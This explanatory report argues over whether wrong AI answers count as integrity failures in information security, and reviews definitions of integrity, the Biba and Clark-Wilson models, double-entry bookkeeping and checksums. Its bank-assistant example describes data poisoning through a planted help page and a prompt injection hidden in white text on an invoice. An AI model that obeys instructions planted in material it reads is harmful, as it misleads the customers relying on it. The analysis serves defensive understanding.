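# Integrity of AI outputs as a security property

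## The three security properties and the case for applying integrity to AI outputs

Information security means protecting information, and the computer systems that hold it, from misuse and damage. Practitioners usually divide that goal into three properties, confidentiality, integrity and availability, known as the "CIA triad". Since 2025, several security researchers have argued that wrong answers from AI systems should be classed as integrity problems, whether or not an attack caused them.

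### The triad and its vocabulary

US federal law defines all three properties in Title 44 of the U.S. Code. *Identifying and Protecting Assets Against Ransomware and Other Destructive Events* (Cawthra, Ekstrom and colleagues, 2020), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes them as the pillars of information security.

Confidentiality means that only people with permission can see information. A bank preserves it when a customer's neighbour cannot read her statement. The law defines integrity as guarding against improper modification or destruction of information. A bank preserves it when no clerk can change a customer's balance without a genuine payment. The legal definition also includes authenticity, which means that information comes from its stated source. Availability means timely and reliable access to information, and it fails when a cash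 machine is out of order.

Integrity has the least settled meaning of the three security properties. NIST's glossary entry for *integrity* lists more than twenty wordings of the definition, and only a few of them require the information to be accurate.

A threat model describes what might damage a system, how it could happen, and what protects the system. The *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026) from W3C, the body that sets web standards, describes threat modeling as listing the threats, including missing safeguards, and then deciding which countermeasures come first. For a bank branch, the list would include robbers, dishonest clerks and burst pipes.

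A vulnerability is a weakness through which such a threat can do harm. NIST's glossary entry *vulnerability* covers weaknesses that a threat source could "exploit" or "trigger", and "trigger" leaves room for accidents. CERT/CC, which coordinates the handling of security flaws, defines the term more broadly in *Vulnerability* as any conditions or behaviours that allow someone or something to violate a security policy, even an unwritten one. Both defects and design decisions can create vulnerabilities.

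An incident is a harmful event or the immediate prospect of one. Title 44 defines it as an occurrence that jeopardises one of the three properties "without lawful authority" or violates a law or security policy. For example, if every clerk knows the combination to a safe, their shared knowledge is a vulnerability, and a theft from the safe is an incident.

### How a language model produces an answer

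In a taxonomy of attacks on AI, NIST (2025) describes generative AI as models that generate content with properties similar to those of their training data. A language model is the kind that generates text. It is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers first train it on a large amount of text, gradually adjusting the weights until the function predicts well which word, or part of a word, comes next. They then refine it for particular tasks, a stage called post-training. Developers increasingly look to this stage for improvements, according to *AI Safety Report 2026*, a heise online article on that year's international scientific review of AI.

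A trained model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it. A program combines the operator's instructions, the user's question and any other material into one long text, called the context, and the model extends that text piece by piece. No step in this basic procedure checks the result against the facts or reliably separates instructions to follow from material only to be read. In *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem*, Schneier and Raghavan (2025) trace much of the insecurity of these systems to the lack of a mechanism in language models for giving some text more authority than other text.

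Retrieval systems and agents make a model more useful but also give errors more ways to enter. A retrieval system searches a collection of documents and copies matching passages into the context, so that the model can use information that wasn't in its training data. An agent is a model "using tools in a loop", a definition that Schneier and Raghavan take from the AI company Anthropic. The model requests an action, such as a database query or a payment. A program carries it out and adds the result to the context, and the model then chooses what to do next.

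### One wrong balance, five causes

Suppose a bank puts an assistant of this kind in its app. A customer asks how much money she has, and the assistant answers £1,240 when her balance is £240. She sends £900 to her landlord that evening, and the payment fails.

When the system works correctly, the model requests a lookup and the bank's ledger returns £240. A program adds that figure to the context, along with any relevant help pages, and the model writes a sentence that includes it. The wrong figure could have come from at least five places.

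- The model invented it. Nobody interfered, and every component ran as designed. This is fabrication, false content that a model generates without an attacker or a malfunction, and most people call it hallucination. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (2025) separates outputs that contradict the input from outputs that the input cannot verify. A model that received £240 and wrote £1,240 has contradicted its input. A model that skipped the lookup and wrote a plausible sum has produced something unverifiable.
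- A fraudster altered the ledger. Here the model reports correctly what the database holds, and a human clerk reading from the same screen would have given the same wrong answer.
- A hardware or software fault changed the number. If the database stores balances as a fixed row of digits, 0240 becomes 1240 when a single bit flips, because the standard character codes for 0 and 1 differ in one bit. A bug that fetched another customer's balance would do as well. When no error message appears, the fault is a case of silent corruption.
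- A planted document misled the model. Somebody slipped a false page into the bank's help collection, according to which the bank treats expected deposits as money already in the account. The customer is expecting £1,000, so the model adds it. This is data poisoning: planting content in training data or in a searched collection so that later outputs change.
- A hidden instruction steered the model. The customer had earlier asked the assistant to read an invoice, and the invoice contained, in white letters on a white page, a command to add £1,000 to every balance. The model followed it as if the bank had given the order. This is prompt injection.

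The customer sees the same sentence in all five cases, but an investigator would find different evidence. Checking the answer against the ledger reveals the invention, the planted page and the hidden instruction. It does not reveal the fraud, because in that case the ledger itself is false, or any fault that occurred inside the database.

Security definitions also treat the two cases differently. A fraudster who edits the ledger jeopardises information without lawful authority, which is clearly an incident. The invented balance is harder to classify because the bank installed the model and authorised it to answer. CERT/CC's definition of a vulnerability is easier to apply. A tendency to invent balances could qualify if the bank has an unwritten policy that the balances it gives are true, though that may be a standard of good service rather than a security policy.

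### The proposal of Schneier and Ottenheimer

Bruce Schneier, a security technologist who lectures at the Harvard Kennedy School, and Davi Ottenheimer, a specialist in digital trust, have made the fullest case for classifying all such failures as integrity failures. They published it in several essays in 2025, some joint and some by Schneier alone, and Schneier presented it at the RSAC security conference in San Francisco in March 2026.

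*The Age of Integrity* (Schneier, 2025) defines integrity in two ways. In the narrow sense, it means that nobody tampers with data in storage or in transit, for example by manipulating a bank balance. In the broad sense, it means that data is correct from collection to deletion, through every use and transformation, so honest mistakes can also violate it.

The same distinction applies to AI outputs. An output has integrity in the strict sense if the intended system produced it from inputs nobody improperly altered and it was delivered unchanged. It has integrity in the broad sense if it is also correct enough for its expected use. Of the five causes in the bank's case, only invention violates the broad sense alone, because the intended system made up the balance from unaltered inputs. The other four violate both.

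Schneier then claims that most attacks on AI systems are integrity attacks. Examples include putting small stickers on a road sign to fool a self-driving car, and prompt injection. In both cases, the model cannot distinguish legitimate data from malicious input. Schneier also includes any attack that manipulates the training data, the model, the input, the output, or the feedback from an interaction that goes back into the model.

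The essay supports its claim that integrity attacks are the majority with examples but no count, and the claim depends heavily on how Schneier classifies attacks. He classifies them by the attacker's route, and since almost every attack on a language model passes through its training data or its input, almost every attack counts as an integrity attack. NIST classifies attacks by the attacker's goal. Its taxonomy has separate categories for availability breakdowns, integrity violations, privacy compromises and misuse of the model, and one technique can appear under several of them. If the hidden instruction in the invoice had made the assistant send the customer's statement to a stranger, Schneier would call it an integrity attack and NIST would call it a privacy compromise, and both would be accurate. Integrity attacks are the majority under Schneier's classification, but showing that they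 are also the majority under NIST's would require evidence.

Schneier's broader claim is that a system that fails to guarantee the accuracy of its data has suffered an integrity breach, even if nobody manipulated anything. He reasons that a website that leaves personal data exposed has likewise suffered a privacy breach, even if no outsider ever looked. By this reasoning, the invented balance is an information security problem.

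The analogy is attractive, but it needs a threshold for accuracy to be workable. An exposed database is a definite fault that an engineer can find and fix. No developer can guarantee that a language model's outputs are accurate, so without a threshold every model in service is always in breach, even when it reports every balance correctly. The phrase "correct enough for its expected use" in the broad sense is an attempt at one. An assistant that suggests film titles can be wrong more often than one that reports balances.

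Schneier came closer to such a threshold at the 2026 conference. SC Media's *RSAC 2026* (2026) reports that his main example was the faulty update that the security company CrowdStrike sent out in July 2024, which grounded flights and shut down hospitals. *The AI Agents of Tomorrow Need Data Integrity* (Ottenheimer and Schneier, 2025) gives the number of Windows computers it crashed as 8.5 million. "Was this a cyber incident? There was no malicious actor," Schneier asked. He answered that it was certainly an integrity failure, and that integrity failures which cause widespread harm are security failures. This position is narrower than the one in the 2025 essay. It drops the need for an attacker but requires serious harm, and one customer's failed rent payment would probably not qualify.

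Ottenheimer and Schneier also divide integrity into four kinds. Input integrity concerns the quality and authenticity of what enters a system. Processing integrity means that the system transforms inputs into outputs correctly. Their example of a failure is the 2003 blackout in the United States and Canada, which affected 55 million people after a control-room process stopped refreshing properly. Storage integrity covers information at rest and in transmission. It failed in 2023, when a corrupted database file halted all departing US flights. The bank's five causes fit these three kinds fairly well: the planted page and the hidden instruction enter as input, the invention happens in processing, and the fraud and the flipped bit occur in storage.

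Their fourth kind, contextual integrity, requires that information flow only in ways that respect the expectations of its setting. A smart speaker that turns family conversation into advertising profiles violates it. Most people would call that a privacy problem, and the recordings may be entirely accurate. In 2023, a bug showed ChatGPT users the titles or contents of other people's conversations. The pair also list this as an integrity failure, but it is at least as clearly a loss of confidentiality. Defining integrity this broadly risks making the term useless for telling failures apart.

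### Why integrity, and why now

Schneier and Ottenheimer (2025), in *Web 3.0 Requires Data Integrity*, support the proposal with a short history of the web in three periods, each with its own main security concern. In the 1990s and early 2000s, organisations rushed to put their material online, and availability mattered most. Social media and online commerce then gathered large amounts of personal data, and confidentiality became the main concern. The coming period, which they call Web 3.0, will be decentralised and full of AI agents that act for people, and integrity will matter most. An agent that moves money based on a wrong balance does damage before anyone has a chance to notice the error. Schneier (2025), in *AI and Trust*, therefore expects integrity to be the main security challenge for future AI systems.

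This history is simplified. Schneier's own examples of integrity measures include double-entry bookkeeping, which is centuries older than the web, and checksums, short codes that reveal whether a file has changed. Banks and database engineers never neglected integrity, so the observation is more accurate as a description of where the security profession and the public have focused their attention. Schneier and his co-author also have a stake in the answer. Inrupt's *Data Integrity* (2025) identifies both as senior staff of Inrupt, a company that builds on Solid, a system for letting people keep their own data, and the essays recommend Solid as part of the remedy. This stake does not affect the argument about AI outputs, which does not depend on Web 3.0.

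Other researchers have since adopted similar language. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) puts incorrect and unreliable responses under integrity, alongside tampered ones. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) defines integrity as preserving the correctness of a model's behaviour, outputs, retrieved documents and stored memories.

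*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats output integrity as one of four parts of integrity. It also complicates the division into three security properties by observing that an overloaded generative system may keep answering with a smaller model or without its retrieval step, whereas an overloaded website visibly goes down. If the bank's assistant skipped the ledger lookup at a busy hour and guessed, a shortage of computing power would give the customer a false balance, which the bank's engineers could reasonably log as an availability failure.

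The proposal leaves two questions open. The first is whether "integrity" describes something that the five wrong balances have in common and that helps people prevent or investigate them, or is only a new name for being wrong. The second is what would follow if the word did fit. Ottenheimer and Schneier complained in a July 2025 essay on the Solid protocol that privacy laws protect the confidentiality of data and that nothing protects its integrity. This is too sweeping, since some reporting duties already cover integrity, but the imbalance is real. The law often requires a bank to write to a customer whose statement leaks, but it is much less clear that anyone has to write to the customer who heard the wrong balance of £1,240.

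## What integrity means: five definitions and what each covers

Whether the false balance of £1,240 is an integrity failure depends on what integrity means, and computer scientists have never settled on one meaning. Sandhu (1993), in *On Five Definitions of Data Integrity*, compared five definitions current at the time. Sandhu, then at George Mason University, considered none of them wrong. They draw the boundary of the subject in different places, and he arranged them from the most general to the most restrictive:

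1. Expected quality: data has integrity to the extent that it meets the quality its users expect.
2. Improper change: integrity means safeguarding data against improper modification.
3. Unauthorised change: integrity means safeguarding data against unauthorised modification.
4. One-way flow: information never passes from less trusted data into more trusted data.
5. No change: data stays exactly as it was, or at least any change is detectable.

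### Expected quality

Under the broadest definition, a thing has integrity if it meets "an a priori expectation of quality" that is adequate in the circumstances. The thing may be data, a program, a machine or a person. Robert Courtney, who chaired a NIST working group on integrity, and Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation wrote this definition for a NIST workshop in January 1989. *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Data Integrity* (Ruthberg and Polk, 1989) reproduces it with both men's comments.

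Courtney explained integrity as freedom from unpleasant surprise. People must know the quality of what they are using, and it must be good enough for their purpose, but it doesn't have to be high. A rough estimate of a house's value has integrity for a buyer who knows it is rough and only wants to see which streets she can afford, but not for a lender who mistakes it for a surveyor's valuation.

According to Sandhu, Courtney and Ware's definition is the only one of the five that includes a liveness requirement. A safety requirement is, roughly, that something bad will not happen, such as a clerk changing a balance without a genuine payment. A liveness requirement is that something good will happen, such as every payment reaching the ledger within an hour. If the bank's payment feed stops, the ledger goes out of date although nobody touches it. Customers expected current figures, so the ledger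 has lost integrity under Courtney and Ware's definition. It has not lost integrity under the other four, because they are concerned with what someone does to data.

Failures to act matter for AI systems too. The facts a language model learned in training go out of date, like a ledger that nobody updates. An assistant that guesses an account balance without looking it up has also failed to act.

One of the workshop's five discussion groups wrote Courtney and Ware's definition as a formula. Quality has *n* attributes, such as accuracy and timeliness, with expected levels *p*₁ to *p*ₙ and measured levels *q*₁ to *q*ₙ. Data has integrity if *q*ᵢ ≥ *p*ᵢ for every *i*. For example, a customer might expect her balance to be exact to the penny and no more than an hour old. Yesterday's balance would lack integrity even if it were exact, because it would be too old. The group preferred a more general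 formula that can give some attributes more weight than others and also accounts for how far one trusts each measurement.

Many participants disliked that the definition was all-or-nothing and wanted degrees of integrity. Sandhu later argued that this disagreement was not fundamental. Real data always deviates somewhat from a perfect state. One can report the size of the deviation as a graded measure, or check whether it is within a tolerance, which gives a yes or no.

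The lack of measurements is a more serious difficulty. A panel that discussed Sandhu's paper in 1993 found that there were no widely used measures of data quality, and that the definition is "almost vacuous" without them. The definition is also very broad. Most people would call labeling a secret file "unclassified" a confidentiality failure, but it is also an integrity failure for anyone who expects labels to be accurate. The 1989 group that wrote the formula similarly objected that the definition could apply equally well to confidentiality and availability, and that it really described acceptability.

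### Improper and unauthorised change

Sandhu and Jajodia (1990), in *Integrity Mechanisms in Database Management Systems*, define integrity as concerned with the improper modification of information. Modification includes inserting and deleting information as well as changing existing information. They leave "improper" for each organisation to define, since no single definition would suit everyone. For a company's accounts, they borrow a rule from David Clark and David Wilson, whose 1987 paper on commercial security had started much of the debate. Under this rule, no user, "even if authorized", may change data in a way that loses or corrupts the company's assets or accounting records.

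European and Canadian criteria for evaluating secure products used the term "unauthorised modification" instead. A change is usually considered authorised if the computer's access controls allow it. *Integrity in Automated Information Systems* (Mayfield, Roskos and colleagues, 1991) gives an example of a change that is authorised but improper, in which an employee who is allowed to transfer money between company accounts makes a fraudulent transfer. Sandhu adds that an administrator who sets permissions wrongly can authorise all kinds of improper changes by mistake. He also believed that most integrity problems come from well-meaning people who are authorised to use the system.

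An unauthorised change can also improve the data. A clerk who has no permission to edit customer records might borrow a colleague's password to correct a misspelt name. Whether this correction is improper depends on the bank's policy, and Sandhu's ordering works here only if the policy treats every unauthorised change as improper.

Current US federal law is on the broader side of this divide, since Title 44 uses the word "improper". An older federal glossary defined data integrity as the state in which computerised data matches its source documents and has not been exposed to alteration or destruction. By 1989 specialists agreed that this definition was too narrow, because computers process and restructure data as well as copy it. A language model's answer is an extreme case, since there is often no single source document to compare it with.

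### One-way flow and no change

The one-way flow definition comes from a 1977 report by Kenneth Biba of the MITRE Corporation. Biba gave data and programs integrity levels, which are labels that show how far they can be trusted. Sandhu treated this definition as a special case of unauthorised change, in which "unauthorised" means that information flowed from a lower level to a higher one. He thought it covered only a very small part of integrity.

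The no-change definition comes from networking. The telecommunications group at the 1989 workshop wanted data to arrive unchanged from a known class of source, with an acceptable degree of confidence. This aim is sensible for a message or a stored file, but applying it to a whole ledger would make every genuine deposit a violation. The most restrictive definition therefore forbids some changes that the most general one allows, and Sandhu's sequence is better understood as narrowing the subject matter than as a set of nested categories.

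### What the workshops settled

The 1989 workshop was the second of two. The first, held in October 1987 at Bentley College in Massachusetts, was a response to Clark and Wilson's argument that security research had served the military's need for confidentiality and neglected businesses' need for integrity. Katzke and Ruthberg (1989), in *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, write that the first workshop's purpose was to reach consensus on a model or set of rules for data integrity. The 38 participants did not reach that consensus. According to Ruthberg and Polk, they agreed that Clark and Wilson had made a good beginning but that their model was not a sufficient foundation for an integrity policy.

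The 66 participants at the second workshop failed to agree on a definition of integrity. One group discussed the attributes of quality for so long that its recorder compared the discussion to counting angels on the end of a pin. The participants did agree on objectives, including accountability, separation of duties, correspondence with the real world, and the principle that a change should occur if and only if it is appropriate. They opposed writing official evaluation criteria for integrity to match the Defense Department's criteria for confidentiality, because they thought it was too early. Later that year, Sandhu (1989) wrote in *Mandatory Controls for Database Integrity* that the workshop had been "unable to make much progress" on the meaning of the word. NIST had planned further workshops on how to measure quality, but they never took place.

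The telecommunications group was the only one of the five to conclude that it could reach its goals without major technical advances. Ruthberg and Polk attributed this to the field's long experience with integrity. The group's narrow definition must also have helped, because a receiver can check whether a message has changed without knowing whether it is true.

### Where accuracy belongs

Database specialists and security researchers disagreed about how accuracy relates to security. C. J. Date, a leading author on databases, defined security as protecting data against unauthorised disclosure, alteration or destruction, and integrity as the accuracy or validity of data. These definitions separate integrity from security, so a fraudster who edits the ledger is a security problem and a clerk who mistypes a deposit is an integrity problem. Sandhu and Jajodia quote Date's definition and reject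 it. They treat accuracy as one part of integrity and integrity as one part of security, which they call the consensus among security researchers.

That overstates the agreement. The 1989 workshop report they cite does say that all the definitions under discussion include accuracy. But Courtney expressly refused to use "integrity" to mean accuracy, completeness or timeliness. He regarded these as attributes of quality, and integrity as the match between quality and expectation.

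Sandhu and Jajodia take the best argument for including accuracy from Clark and Wilson. If a company's inventory record doesn't match the goods in its warehouse, it hardly matters that the balance sheet matches the record. The drawback is that a computer can't detect such an error from its own records, so someone has to count the goods. Including accuracy therefore makes security staff responsible for facts that access controls and checksums can't establish.

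Donn Parker, a security consultant who took part in both workshops, moved accuracy out of integrity. *A New Framework for Information Security to Avoid Information Anarchy* (Parker, 1995) adds authenticity, utility and possession to the triad, making six properties. Possession fails when burglars take every copy of a company's files, even if they never read them. Utility fails when someone encrypts the only copy of a file and loses the key, since the owner still has the file but can't use it. For Parker, information has integrity if it is whole, sound and unimpaired, and authenticity if it is genuine and conforms to fact.

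Parker lists confirming account balances as an authenticity control, so he would presumably have put the false £1,240 under authenticity. His definition of authenticity covers both a genuine source and true content, but a letter that really comes from the bank may contain a wrong figure. In security, "authenticity" usually refers only to the source. European data protection law, like Parker, separates accuracy from integrity.

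Parker's distinction between integrity and authenticity is also very fine. In his example, a software company delivered an accounts program without its check for duplicate payments, which let an accountant embezzle money. Parker writes that the program lacked integrity because the check was missing, but would have lacked authenticity if the check had been present and faulty. By the same reasoning, an assistant that skips the ledger lookup lacks integrity, and one that performs the lookup but misreports the result lacks authenticity. The distinction may help an engineer who has to repair the assistant, but it puts some fabrications under integrity and others under authenticity.

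### Data integrity and system integrity

Sandhu limited his comparison to data and mostly assumed that hardware and system software work properly. That simplification doesn't work for AI outputs, because the model that produces the data is itself software. Mayfield and colleagues, writing for the US National Computer Security Center, distinguish data integrity, which concerns the objects a system processes, from system integrity, which is the successful and correct operation of computing resources.

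The bank can lose data integrity without losing system integrity, and vice versa. If a fraudster alters the ledger with a stolen password, the data is false but the software still works. If a bug fetches another customer's balance, the system has malfunctioned even though every record in the ledger is correct. The invented balance is harder to classify because every component ran as designed. Whether the system operated correctly depends on whether "correctly" means following its design or giving the right answer. Mayfield and colleagues lean towards the second meaning, since they want a system to perform as its users expect. They also concluded that a single definition of integrity is unnecessary, and offered a framework of several goals instead.

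### The wrong balance under each definition

The table applies each definition to the five causes of the wrong balance, using the flipped bit as the example of a fault. "Yes" means the event is an integrity failure under that definition.

| Definition | Invented balance | Altered ledger | Flipped bit | Planted page | Hidden instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected quality (Courtney and Ware) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
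| Improper change (Sandhu and Jajodia) | Doubtful | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Improper change or destruction, plus authenticity (Title 44) | Doubtful | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unauthorised change (European and Canadian criteria) | No | If the fraudster lacked permission | No | If the author lacked permission | No |
| One-way flow (Biba) | Depends on the model's level | If the fraudster's level was lower | No | If the page's level was lower | Yes |
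| No change (networking) | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Wholeness (Parker) | Only if the model skipped the lookup | Arguable | Arguable | No | No |

The invented balance is a clear integrity failure only under Courtney and Ware's definition. It is doubtful under the improper-change definitions because the ledger still reads £240. Sandhu and Jajodia count inserting new information as modification, so if the bank's app saves the answer to the customer's file, that could be called an improper insertion. If the answer only appears on her screen, no stored information has changed. Under these definitions, whether the false answer is an integrity failure would depend on whether the app keeps a record, which is a poor basis for classifying it.

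Under the usual reading of the unauthorised-change definition, the hidden instruction is not an integrity failure. The customer was allowed to submit the invoice and the assistant was allowed to read it, so nobody broke an access rule. Biba's definition covers it because text from an outside invoice influenced a balance that should depend only on the ledger. But even harmless influence from the invoice would violate his rule. The no-change definition covers neither the invoice nor the planted page, since both reached the model unaltered.

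Four of the five causes, all except invention, are failures under the improper-change definition. The strict sense of output integrity adapts that definition from stored data to answers. It requires that nobody has improperly altered the inputs, which covers the dishonest clerk who has permission to edit the ledger. Alteration has to include inserting new material, as with the planted page, and text that enters the context as something to read but then works as a command, as in the invoice. The strict sense also requires that the answer come from the intended system. This brings in system integrity, because a database with a flipped bit or a bug is not working as the bank intended. Finally, the answer must arrive unchanged, a condition that comes from the networking definition and covers tampering on the way to the customer's phone.

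The broad sense adds Courtney and Ware's expectation of quality to the strict conditions, so it is more demanding than their definition applied to the answer alone. Suppose an intruder replaces the bank's model with another, and the replacement happens to report £240. The customer receives a balance of the quality she expected, but the output lacks integrity in both senses. Now suppose the payment feed stops and the assistant faithfully reports yesterday's balance. That output has integrity in the strict sense, but not in the broad sense if the customer needs today's figure.

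Courtney and Ware's definition applies to processes as well as data, so it also matters whether one is judging the assistant or a single answer. Another of the 1989 groups proposed that a thing has integrity if it meets a specification with a given level of confidence or probability. An assistant that reports 9,999 of 10,000 balances correctly might meet the bank's specification, even though one customer hears a wrong balance. This report applies the broad sense to the single answer.

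The bank could try to lower the expectation by warning customers that answers may be wrong. Under Courtney's definition, the warning matters somewhat, because a customer who has read it should be less surprised by an error. But Courtney also required that data be useful for its intended purpose, and a balance that has to be checked elsewhere is of little use to a customer who needs to know whether she can pay her rent.

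## How databases and financial systems protect integrity

People had working methods for protecting integrity even though they could not agree on what it means. Most of the ideas are in two formal models. Biba's 1977 model controls which data may influence which other data. Clark and Wilson's 1987 model controls which programs may change data and which users may run them. Accountants and database engineers add their own checks.

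### Biba's integrity levels

Biba presented his model in *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a MITRE report for the US Air Force, which wanted a computer that people with different clearances could share. After earlier work on who may read secrets, Biba addressed who may change information. One of his examples is a database of transport routes that anyone may read, but that a saboteur could alter to wreck military logistics in an emergency. A secrecy label cannot show that data is open to all readers but must be protected from tampering, so Biba added integrity levels.

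The model divides a computer system into subjects, which are active programs working for users, and objects, which are passive stores such as files. Write il(s) for the level of a subject *s* and il(o) for the level of an object *o*. An object's level reflects the damage that sabotaging it could do, and a subject's level reflects how far its user deserves trust. Biba's strict policy has three rules:

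- *s* may read *o* only if il(s) ≤ il(o).
- *s* may write to *o* only if il(o) ≤ il(s).
- *s*₁ may call on another program *s*₂ only if il(s₂) ≤ il(s₁).

Suppose a bank gives its ledger level 3, staff notes level 2 and files from customers level 1. A level 3 program may write to all three but read only the ledger. A level 1 program may read all three but write only to customer files. These rules reverse the ones for confidentiality, which keep secrets from reaching people with lower clearance.

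The write rule prevents direct sabotage, and the read rule prevents indirect sabotage, in which a trusted program does damage because it relied on bad data. Biba compared direct sabotage to an assault with a knife and indirect sabotage to poison in someone's food.

Together, the two rules prevent information from reaching a higher integrity level than the one it started from, however many programs it passes through. Suppose information passes from object *o*₁ to object *o*ₙ₊₁ through a chain of programs, where each program *s*ᵢ reads *o*ᵢ and writes to *o*ᵢ₊₁. The write rule gives il(*o*ᵢ₊₁) ≤ il(*s*ᵢ), and the read rule gives il(*s*ᵢ) ≤ il(*o*ᵢ). Joining these inequalities along the chain gives il(*o*ₙ₊₁) ≤ il(*o*₁).

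The drawback is that trusted programs can read very little. A customer's payment instruction is a level 1 file, so the program that updates the ledger may not read it, and the bank cannot record the payment.

Biba's low-water-mark policy permits the reading but lowers the reader's level afterwards:

il′(s) = min{il(s), il(o)}

A level 3 program that reads a level 1 file drops to level 1 and can no longer write to the ledger. Biba disliked this result because a program can lock itself out of its own work by reading the wrong file, and only a restart restores its level. He also considered lowering the level of every object that a contaminated program writes to. Careless programs would then lower everything to the lowest level in the system, and the policy would reveal improper changes without preventing any. A milder variant only tracks the least trusted information that could have influenced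 each object. This would help an investigator who has found one bad file determine which records it may have reached.

The fourth option, the ring policy, keeps the write rule but lets programs read anything, so each program must check what it reads. Microsoft's Windows Vista later used levels in a similar way, running Internet Explorer at a low level so that an attacker who took over the browser should not have been able to change system files.

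None of these policies deals with a program that is wrong to begin with. For Biba, a program has integrity if it keeps to a well-defined code of behaviour, whether or not that code is a good one. He assumed that someone had verified the program before it went into service. He classed a malicious or, "more likely, incorrect" program as an internal threat and left that problem to specialists in program verification. The assistant that invents a balance of £1,240 is an internal threat of this kind.

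### Clark and Wilson's certified procedures

Clark and Wilson based their model on business accounting. Constrained data items are data that the integrity rules protect, such as ledger balances. Unconstrained data items are all other data, including whatever a customer types. A transformation procedure is a program allowed to change constrained data, and an integrity verification procedure is a program that checks whether constrained data is valid.

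Nine rules connect these parts. Five are certification rules (C1 to C5), which require a person to judge whether a program or an arrangement is sound. Four are enforcement rules (E1 to E4), which the computer applies. Suppose a customer with £240 in her account sends her landlord £50:

1. Her instruction arrives as unconstrained data. The payment procedure checks that the recipient's account exists and that she has enough money, and then accepts or rejects the instruction. Someone must have certified that it handles every possible input properly (C5).
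2. The system confirms who is making the request (E3). It consults a list of permitted combinations of user, procedure and data, and refuses any that are missing (E2). Only procedures certified for the ledger may change it (E1).
3. The procedure subtracts £50 from one account and adds £50 to the other. Its certifier must have established that it always turns valid data into valid data (C2).
4. It adds enough detail to a log for an auditor to reconstruct the payment (C4).
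5. At the end of the day, a verification procedure checks that the whole ledger is valid (C1).

The list of permitted combinations must also separate duties, so that no one person can complete and conceal a fraud (C3). Only the person who certifies a procedure may change who can use it, and that person must not run it (E4).

The model rests on a proof by induction. If the ledger was valid when the verification procedure last ran, and only certified procedures that preserve validity have changed it since, then the ledger is still valid.

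Clark and Wilson argued that integrity levels could not do this job. A level determines whether a clerk may write to the ledger, but not what the clerk may enter. A business wants to let the clerk post a payment without letting them type in a new balance. Levels also do not help when a payment instruction starts at level 1 and has to end up in a level 3 ledger. Somebody must exempt a program from Biba's rules so that it can move the instruction up, and the ledger's safety then depends on how well that program checks its input, which is the subject of rule C5.

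Other researchers soon replied that levels were enough if combined with some additional categories and a few partly trusted programs. Nash and Poland, in *Some Conundrums Concerning Separation of Duty*, answered them with an example from a purchasing department, where staff enter an invoice, verify it and authorise payment. A purchasing officer may verify invoices, and may enter them when the clerks are busy, but must never verify one that he entered. A fixed label shows only which tasks his role allows, so it cannot stop him doing both to the same invoice. Nash and Poland proposed storing the identity of everyone who has worked on an invoice in that invoice's label. They accepted that one of the level-based designs could enforce the rule, but only by adding a check that an auditor would regard as the main control.

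*Separation of Duties in Computerized Information Systems* (Sandhu, 1990) developed the same idea with the example of a cheque. Tom, a clerk, prepares a voucher; Dick, a supervisor, approves it; and Harry, another clerk, issues the cheque. The voucher records who performed each step, so if Tom also tries to issue the cheque, the system blocks him. The account changes only as a side effect of a voucher completing all its steps. Fraud would require all three people to collude.

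### What double entry catches and misses

The oldest test of a ledger is whether its two sides agree. In double-entry bookkeeping, every event produces at least two entries, a debit and a credit of equal value. When a customer deposits cash, the bank debits its cash account, because it has more cash, and credits the customer's account, because it owes the customer more.

A hypothetical bank holds £1,000 in cash and has two customers, the tenant with a balance of £240 and her landlord with £760. The landlord deposits £100. The table shows the bank's books after a correct entry and after each of five errors.

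| What the clerk records | Cash (debit) | Tenant (credit) | Landlord (credit) | Total credits | Do the sides agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The deposit, correctly | £1,100 | £240 | £860 | £1,100 | Yes |
| £100 in cash, but £1,000 for the landlord | £1,100 | £240 | £1,760 | £2,000 | No, £900 apart |
| £1,000 on both sides | £2,000 | £240 | £1,760 | £2,000 | Yes |
| £100 in the tenant's account | £1,100 | £340 | £760 | £1,100 | Yes |
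| Nothing | £1,000 | £240 | £760 | £1,000 | Yes |
| The deposit, plus an invented £1,000 from the tenant | £2,100 | £1,240 | £860 | £2,100 | Yes |

The check finds one error in five. It catches errors that affect only one side of the books and misses those that affect both sides equally, so a fraudster who understands bookkeeping will enter a matching debit and credit. The error in the last row produces the false balance of £1,240, yet the books still agree to the penny.

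### Constraints, transactions and checksums

Database software can reject some bad entries as they arrive by checking them against constraints, which are conditions that stored data must satisfy. A bank's database might require that every amount be a number, that no two accounts share an account number, that every payment refer to an existing account, and that no balance fall below the customer's overdraft limit. These constraints would block a payment to an account that doesn't exist, but not a balance wrongly entered as £1,240 instead of £240, since both are possible balances.

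Other errors come from interruptions. A £50 transfer debits one account and then credits another, and if the power fails between the two changes, £50 disappears. A database therefore treats both changes as one atomic transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all. It writes the changes to a log, and after a crash it uses the log to finish or undo them. It also keeps simultaneous transactions from interfering with each other. Without that protection, two cash machines could each read a balance of £240, pay out £200 and record £40 remaining. The bank would have paid out £400, but its ledger would show only £200 withdrawn.

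Sandhu considers a database transaction "precisely equivalent" to Clark and Wilson's transformation procedure, because both turn one correct state into another. The equivalence holds only if the programmer wrote the transaction correctly. The database software guarantees that both halves of a transfer happen, but not that the money goes to the right recipient.

A checksum helps detect changes to stored data. The simplest kind adds up the digits. The balance 0240 gives 6, so if the record later reads 1240, the sum of 7 shows that it has changed. Swapping two digits to make 0420 would still give 6, so practical checksums also take account of each digit's position. An attacker who alters the balance can recalculate an ordinary checksum to match. A message authentication code prevents this by including a secret key in the calculation, so only someone with the key can produce a valid code. Both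 methods detect only changes made after the checksum or code was computed, so neither can detect that a clerk mistyped the balance beforehand.

### Reconciliation with the outside world

Some errors in a ledger can be found only by comparing it with something outside it. In the example above, an employee who counts the cash drawer will find £1,100, which exposes the £1,000 typed on both sides, the missing deposit and the invented one. The count does not expose the £100 in the wrong account, because the cash is all there. The landlord can find that error by comparing a bank statement with the deposit slip. The bank needs both checks because each detects only some of the errors.

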